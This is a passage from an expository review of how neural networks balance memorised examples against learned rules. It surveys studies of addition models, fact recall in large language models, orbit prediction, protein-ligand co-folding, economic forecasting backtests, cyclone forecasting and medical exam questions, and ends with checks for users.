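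The model learned to add before it memorised the wrong answers in its training data. At 4,000 training steps, it gave the true sums for almost all of the corrupted examples, although it had never seen those answers. It began to memorise the wrong answers after about 5,000 steps. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all of them and still added unseen numbers almost perfectly.

The researchers then looked at how the trained model handled a corrupted sum. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see what first digit the model would have given if it had stopped there. In the second-to-last layer, the result was the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. In the last layer, the model switched to the memorised digit, giving it about 100% of the time and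 the true digit about 0% of the time.

The first digit of a sum is the easiest to estimate, so this alone doesn't show that the model had worked out the whole answer. But when the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum almost perfectly. It could still add these numbers, even though it had memorised a wrong answer.

To find out whether recalling a memorised answer depended on the calculation, Du and colleagues used a second task with an intermediate step that is easy to identify. An eight-layer model learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work this out, the model has to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. When the researchers removed the information about Drew from the activations, the memorised wrong answer became much less probable, even though recalling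 it does not require identifying Drew. The effect was largest in one of the early layers, and it was smaller than the effect on correct answers to new questions. Recall therefore relied partly on the reasoning step and partly on other parts of the question.

In the addition model, the researchers could see how individual neurons changed. One was active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, a pattern much like the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described. The training data wrongly gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108. The correct answer, 7564, falls in the neuron's second range, but once the model had memorised the error, the neuron's activation for this sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Its general pattern stayed much the same. When the researchers restored the earlier activations, the memorised answers mostly disappeared and accuracy on new sums hardly changed.

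Merullo and colleagues obtained a similar result with an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. Their edit reduced the share of mislabelled images given the false label from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised the share given the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. In both experiments, the right answer reappeared after the memorised one was removed, which would be hard to explain if memorising these examples had replaced what the network had learned.

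This differs from the clock-arithmetic networks, in which a memorising circuit came first and a rule later displaced it. It also doesn't mean that memorising is always harmless. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on artificial languages for up to a million steps. In one language, every string had six words from a vocabulary of 60, arranged by a simple grammar that allowed two million strings. Encoding a string without using the grammar takes 6 × log₂ 60, or 35.4 bits. A model that has learned the grammar but memorised no particular string needs log₂ 2,000,000, or 20.9 bits. If it encodes a training string in fewer bits than that, the difference is unintended memorisation.

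At first, the models improved equally on training and unseen strings, with both approaching 20.9 bits. The smallest model stayed there. In the two larger ones, the training strings later fell below that level while the unseen strings became harder to predict. In an experiment on a simpler language, the researchers invented words by taking points in the empty space between the model's representations of real words. Early in training, the model treated a point near the middle of a category as a member of it. After very long training, the largest model no longer treated even the exact centre as a member. Continued memorising eroded the general structure here, whereas Du and colleagues' model could still add after memorising a few wrong sums.

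### Facts that a model holds but does not produce

Removing components from a model can't show whether a lost fact has been erased or just can't be retrieved. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased anything, and they expect that further training could restore the memorised material. Wrong answers from an intact model are ambiguous in the same way, because the model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

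In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google and the Technion (2026) tried to separate the two cases. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They could not inspect the parameters of the leading commercial models, so they inferred what was stored from the models' behaviour. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the preceding part of the article, without time to reason. It counted as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis first played, and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk.

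GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it. Across the models designed to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored.

Rare facts were the hardest to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored almost as many of the facts from the least visited articles (94.5%) as from the most visited (99.5%), but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the stored facts in the first group, compared with 84.6% in the second. Reversed questions were also harder than direct ones for nearly all the models, but not when the right answer appeared in a list of options. The models therefore had some record of the link in both directions.

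The gap between storage and recall results partly from the definitions. A model had to succeed at only one of two tasks for a fact to count as stored, but at all four questions for it to count as known. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 75% of the time. The opening of the article may also help a model infer a fact it never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. Testing the models on similar facts from after their training cutoff would show how often this happens. Neither problem explains why reasoning helped so much more with facts the models had apparently stored.

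These results affect how to read many other tests, because an improvement from written reasoning is not enough to classify an answer as generalisation. The extra text may help the model remember an answer rather than work it out. This is probably what happens with the Oasis question, which requires no working out.

### How far the analyst's labels matter

Evidence from inside a model is most convincing when researchers predict the effect of changing the model's internal features and then make the change. Claude 3.5 Haiku could complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by recalling the whole sentence or by first identifying the state as Texas. Lindsey and colleagues found features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored sentence about Dallas could not have produced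 that answer, so the model was using the intermediate step. It was also using a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and most of the prompts they studied involved several parallel routes. Many answers may therefore combine recall and reasoning, and the question is how much the model relied on each.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that traces like this can show whether a model took a superficial route or one that resembles understanding. In its example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a medical prompt about a pregnant patient and represented pre-eclampsia, which the prompt had not named, before suggesting a symptom to ask about. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features representing pre-eclampsia, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness. On another medical prompt, though, they could not tell from the trace whether the model had weighed two diagnoses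 or had suggested chest pain only because the case involved the heart.

This evidence depends heavily on how researchers label what they find. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features by hand. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into their categories, but they chose the categories themselves and counted a neuron as a match if enough of its strongest responses fit. Kripke's problem also applies to these labels. Lindsey and colleagues plotted their addition features on sums of numbers from 0 to 99, and a feature that fits "6 plus 9" on all of those sums could still do something else for larger numbers. That feature is also active in journal citations, which makes its label more credible because nobody chose the label with citations in mind.

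Software can now do some of the labelling. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically groups and names the parts of a circuit, and reports tests on Llama 3.1 8B with questions like the one about Dallas. Earlier work had found nearly the same two steps in that model as in Claude. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a similar method for Gemma 2 2B, in which a language model writes prompts that vary one concept at a time. Automation makes labelling faster and easier to repeat, but a language model can describe a feature wrongly, just as a person can.

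Failing to find a rule is weak evidence that the model lacks one. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those cases, the trace covers a small part of the computation, and it describes the replacement model, which only approximates the original. The method also guarantees part of the predicted effect on other features, so some of the checks are not fully independent. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on whether the original model's answer changes.

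Little of this work examines leading models. Du and colleagues trained tiny networks, as did Wang and colleagues. The other studies mostly used models with 2 billion to 8 billion parameters, and at most 70 billion. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a commercial product, but Anthropic released it in October 2024 as its lightweight model. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words, and noted that models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but only by asking them questions.

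## Predictions in science, forecasting and medicine

People who rely on a model's predictions can seldom inspect its circuits. They usually have a test score instead, and how well that score predicts the model's performance on their own cases depends partly on how the model gets its answers.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of cases that resemble its training data and 60% of cases that don't. If 90% of the cases in a test are familiar, the model is right on 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% of them. In a hospital where half the cases are unfamiliar, the same model is right on 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%. Its error rate rises from 8.5% to 22.5% because the mix of cases has changed.

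The test can also lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. A second model that gets 85% right on both kinds of case would score lower than the first on the test but higher in the hospital, at 85% against 77.5%. The first model is the better choice only where more than about 71% of cases are familiar.

Knowing how a model makes its predictions helps users judge cases that the test left out. If the model compares each case with stored examples, they should expect more errors where there is no close example, or where the closest one has a different answer. If it applies a rule, they should check whether the rule's conditions hold.

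### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force *F* that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance *r* between them:

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Newton's law also covers problems that the ellipses don't, such as a falling apple. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would make the same step from orbits to Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen. Its squared error one step ahead was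 about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

To find out what the model had learned, they looked at how it extrapolated from a little new data. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, has three steps:

1. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the quantities that Newton's laws use, which are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these make up the "state". Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.
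2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset and have it predict the answers for other orbits.
3. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions, as they do from a comparison method that receives the state directly.

The orbit model did poorly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

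The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the true gravitational forces at 1% of the points in our own solar system's orbits, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used software to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance.

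The same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a method that was given the true state. That method only looked up the two most similar examples, so it did not apply a law either. The test therefore shows more about whether a model represents the right quantities than whether it applies a law to them.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, but the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and didn't mention forces. Like Gick and Holyoak's students before the hint, the models may have learned the principle without recognising that it applied.

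### Objections to the orbit experiment

Fine-tuning changes the model, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment without changing the model's parameters, training only a linear probe to predict the force from the model's activations. On 50 tests outside the range of the training data, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for a fully fine-tuned model. A similar probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the model had computed something useful about the force.

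They blame the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. They also found that fine-tuning weakened the model's information about speed and distance. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vafa and colleagues' larger test used stars of many different masses. The model may also not have used the information the probe found. The probe's average error was 24.5%, so it found only an approximation to Newton's law.

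Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the original model failed to work out the force because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had learned this only roughly. Because the force depends on distance, the model would have struggled to work it out without an accurate map of positions.

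They trained new models on plain numerical coordinates, adding some noise to make the models robust to their own errors. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. The table shows how well a linear probe could recover two kinds of quantity from the activations, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Past positions available | Forces (Newton) | Shape of the ellipse (Kepler) |
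|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |

Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws, because they give a planet's location and velocity. With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. The models given more positions also predicted orbits more accurately, since fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between these models by their prediction scores would have favoured the one that represented the forces less well.

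The model's size is another possible problem. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to calling a model with 109 million parameters a foundation model, when the largest language models are about 10,000 times bigger. The short test of three language models only partly answers this objection. The article also took the result as a sign that AI was not ready to make scientific discoveries. The mathematical proofs of 2026 have since made that conclusion out of date.

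None of the objections shows that the original model used Newton's law to predict orbits. But it hadn't just memorised orbits either, because it predicted new ones almost perfectly. It seems to have learned a narrower rule that predicts positions in any ordinary orbit but fails to predict forces.

### How drugs fit into proteins

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a ligand and its position in the pocket a pose. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together, and drug developers want to use them on molecules that nobody has made.

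To test this, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues built a benchmark called Runs N' Poses (*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, 2026). It contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes published after September 2021, the training cutoff for the four models they tested. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data and scored the similarity from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage of the pocket that the two complexes share, multiplied by how closely the ligands' poses overlap. If 80% of the pocket matches and the poses overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40.

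A prediction counted as a success if it placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true pose and the ligand's distances to the protein were also accurate. All four models were less accurate on cases that were less similar to the training data.

Škrinjar and colleagues checked whether the unfamiliar complexes were just harder, a possibility that usually weakens such comparisons. They ran a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a pocket. When they supplied the true shape of the protein, the program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were no harder physically.

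Another test used a simple copying method, which took the pose of the ligand in the most similar training complex and fitted the new ligand to it. For very familiar complexes, its success rate came close to AlphaFold 3's when only the ligand's position counted. This shows that a high score on such complexes requires little more than copying, though it doesn't prove that AlphaFold 3 copies.

Most tests consist largely of familiar complexes. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses had a similarity above 50, and so did 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, a widely used older benchmark. Testing on structures published after the training cutoff is not enough to rule out memorisation, because new structures often resemble old ones.

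Newer models have the same problem. Boltz-2 trained on nearly two more years of structures than its predecessor, which made more of the test cases familiar but did not clearly improve results on the unfamiliar ones. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands with a similarity below 20. AlphaFold 3 did best, with 29% correct, and the others got 16% to 28%. Adding the paper's own method brought three of the models to 24% to 29%.

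Scores on Runs N' Poses as a whole are much higher. The developers of *Pearl* (2025) report success rates of 85.2% for their model and 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. The scoring rules differ, so the gap between 74.4% and 29% is only a rough guide. Pearl also struggles with complexes unlike its training data, according to the blog post *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*.

### Pockets that should no longer hold the drug

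Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered the pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind in its original pose. They tested three versions of the protein, each replacing every amino acid that touched the ligand. The first used glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what held the ligand in place. The second used phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket. The third replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

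AlphaFold 3 predicted structures for 285 complexes. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% had the ligand in its true pose when the pocket was intact. After the changes to the pocket, between 42% and 52% still had the ligand in its original pose. The model's confidence was little help in identifying these predictions.

The researchers inferred the expected results from chemistry, since nobody had measured the structures of the altered proteins. An emptied pocket might still hold a ligand loosely, so the filled pockets are better evidence. In detailed tests on one protein, some models left the ligand in a filled pocket with its atoms overlapping those of the protein, which is physically impossible. But when the researchers gradually altered a sugar so that it should no longer fit, one model moved it out of the pocket after the first change, and two others moved it out step by step.

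### A large test with a different result

In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) found much less dependence on familiarity. They measured how 551 unpublished ligands bind to Mac1, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, and 489 of the structures were clear enough to compare with predictions. The models AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 got about 70% of the poses right, Boltz-2 got 53%, and a docking program got 40%. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful relation to how closely a ligand resembled those in its training data.

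The two results can be reconciled because Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, while Škrinjar and colleagues compared their poses in the pocket. All 551 ligands bind at the same site, many through the same few contacts, and up to 326 earlier structures of Mac1 with a ligand were public before the models' cutoffs. A chemically new ligand could therefore bind in a pose similar to one in those structures. AlphaFold 3 did badly where the protein itself changed shape. It predicted none of the 20 cases in which a loop of the protein had swung open, and only four of the 19 in which part of the chain had twisted.

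*MIRAGE* (2026) supports the idea that familiarity with the protein matters most, at least for predicting how strongly a ligand binds. Accuracy depended on whether the training data represented the protein's family well, and similarity between ligands made no clear difference. A drug developer designing new molecules for a well-studied protein may therefore trust these models more than one working on a little-studied protein.

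### Forecasts of the past

Economists usually test a forecasting method with a backtest, in which they apply it to past dates and compare the forecasts with what happened. A language model's training data may already contain the true values. Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu (2025) asked a model for past values of economic and financial variables. According to *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often gave values from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Neither telling it to use only information from before a certain date nor hiding identifying details prevented this.

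Such recall can make a forecaster look much better than it is. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2024, and a backtest covers the 120 months up to then. If the model remembers the unemployment rate for half of those months and misses by an average of 0.4 percentage points in the others, its average error in the backtest is 0.2 points. Its average error for future months will be 0.4 points. Because a remembered value looks the same as an excellent forecast, the backtest can't show how much of the accuracy came from memory.

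A backtest is valid only if each forecast uses only information that was available at the time. A language model's forecast can draw on everything stored in its parameters. *Large Language Models* (2024), a guide for economists, therefore addresses leakage from the training data through the choice of model and study design. Researchers can use a model whose training data end before the test period begins, but they need someone who knows the data to guarantee the end date. They also need the economic figures as first published, since statistical agencies often revise them later.

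Telling a model to answer as if it were 2015 doesn't ensure that it uses only information available then. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve study in which models recalled the dates of economic announcements only approximately, sometimes missing by several days. Without accurate release dates, a model can't reliably exclude later figures.

The safest test is to record forecasts before the answers exist. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) collects models' estimates of economic indicators before the official figures are released. This rules out recall of the answer, but it is slow, because a monthly indicator gives only 12 results a year. By the time there are enough results to judge a model, its developer may have replaced it.

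### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A similar question is whether AI weather models can forecast events of a kind missing from the records. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet with and without the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5), then tested them on category 5 storms. Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data hardly affected accuracy on global weather overall, but the model trained only on weaker storms could not forecast category 5 storms accurately.

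The researchers also trained versions of FourCastNet on data with the strong storms removed from only one ocean region. These versions had some skill at forecasting category 5 storms there, so they could apply what they had learned from strong storms elsewhere. FourCastNet could not generalise in the same way to storms stronger than any in its training data.

AI forecasts of hurricanes have become very good. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. In that year's Atlantic season, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths better than the leading physics-based models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three leading AI models on 178 cyclones. The two designed for operational use outperformed a leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than across the globe as a whole.

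These successes are consistent with the experiment, because operational models train on records that include strong storms, and most new storms resemble earlier ones. In *TCBench* (2026), which compares AI and physics-based models, most models had little or no ability to predict when a storm would strengthen rapidly. A model trained specifically for extreme events did much better, as did some models with statistically corrected output. A model's average error over a season is therefore good evidence of how well it will predict the next ordinary hurricane, but weak evidence of how well it will predict one stronger than any on record.

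### Medical questions without the familiar answer

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) altered questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice test. In one question, it replaced the right answer, "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. A model that had learned to connect the symptoms with "Reassurance" could no longer pick that answer, but one that could rule out the other options should still succeed.

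The researchers altered 100 questions and kept the 68 for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models did worse on the altered questions. The drop in accuracy ranged from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 to about 38 for Llama 3.3 70B. It was smallest for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which do extended reasoning before they answer.

As with other altered problems, some of the fall may have come from the questions becoming harder. Recognising a good treatment is easier than ruling out every alternative, and a cautious doctor might prefer an acceptable option to "none". The study didn't test doctors on the same questions, so it can't show how much of the fall came from memorisation. It also covered only models from 2024 and early 2025.

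The result still matters for medical use, because patients don't arrive with a list of options and a doctor sometimes has to recognise that none of the usual explanations fits. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* tested eight models on four clinical benchmarks and found that they often answered inconsistently when the usual assumptions of multiple-choice tests no longer held. Smaller models were the least consistent. A high score on a medical exam is therefore weak evidence that a model will detect when a case is unusual.

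### When stored examples are the better guide

For many predictions, a stored example is more reliable than a rule. A model can't work out a drug's brand name or the gene behind a rare disease from a general principle, so it has to have seen these facts. Feldman makes a similar argument about rare cases.

Copying can also work well for predicting a ligand's pose, meaning how it sits in a protein. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* discusses a blind challenge on coronavirus proteins. One of them, the main protease, is a well-studied drug target with so many known poses that there was little need to work out each new one from physics. Fitting new ligands to the poses of known ones gave a success rate of about 70%. Several co-folding entries exceeded 80%, but methods that used deep learning only for docking reached at most 29%.

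Memorised facts are most useful when a user can check them. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models had stored many rare facts that they often failed to retrieve. For a dose or a drug interaction, putting the reference text in the prompt is safer than relying on the model's memory.

### Checks that a user can run

The most useful check is to measure accuracy separately for cases at different distances from the training data. Users can then estimate the accuracy for their own mix of cases, as in the hospital example. The test needs enough unfamiliar cases, though. If only ten cases in a test of 100 are unfamiliar, and the model's true accuracy on such cases is 60%, its score on those ten could easily be anywhere from 30% to 90%. About 90 unfamiliar cases would narrow the margin to roughly 10 points either way.

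The measure of distance from the training data has to suit the task. Earlier tests of co-folding models treated a protein as new if its sequence was less than 40% identical to any in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues found that many proteins that passed this test had nearly the same pocket and ligand pose as one in the training data. If the training data is secret, users can compare a model's performance on cases from before and after the training cutoff, or on common and rare cases, but these are only rough substitutes for measuring distance.

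A second check is to compare the model with a method that copies the answer from the most similar known case. If the model does no better, its score is no evidence that it can do more than copy. The comparison is most informative on cases where the correct answer differs from that of the most similar known case.

Users can also change a detail that should change the prediction, such as a patient's allergy or an amino acid that holds a drug in place. If the prediction stays the same, the model may be ignoring that detail. This test requires someone who knows how the prediction should change.

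A model's confidence scores need testing too. Škrinjar and colleagues found that the score that best separated right from wrong poses ranged from 0.75 for one model to 0.99 for another, so a score of 0.9 means different things in different models. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) proposes checking instead whether a model's repeated predictions for the same complex agree, and uses 25 predictions per complex. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less reassuring, because a model that has memorised a pose may give the same wrong answer every time.
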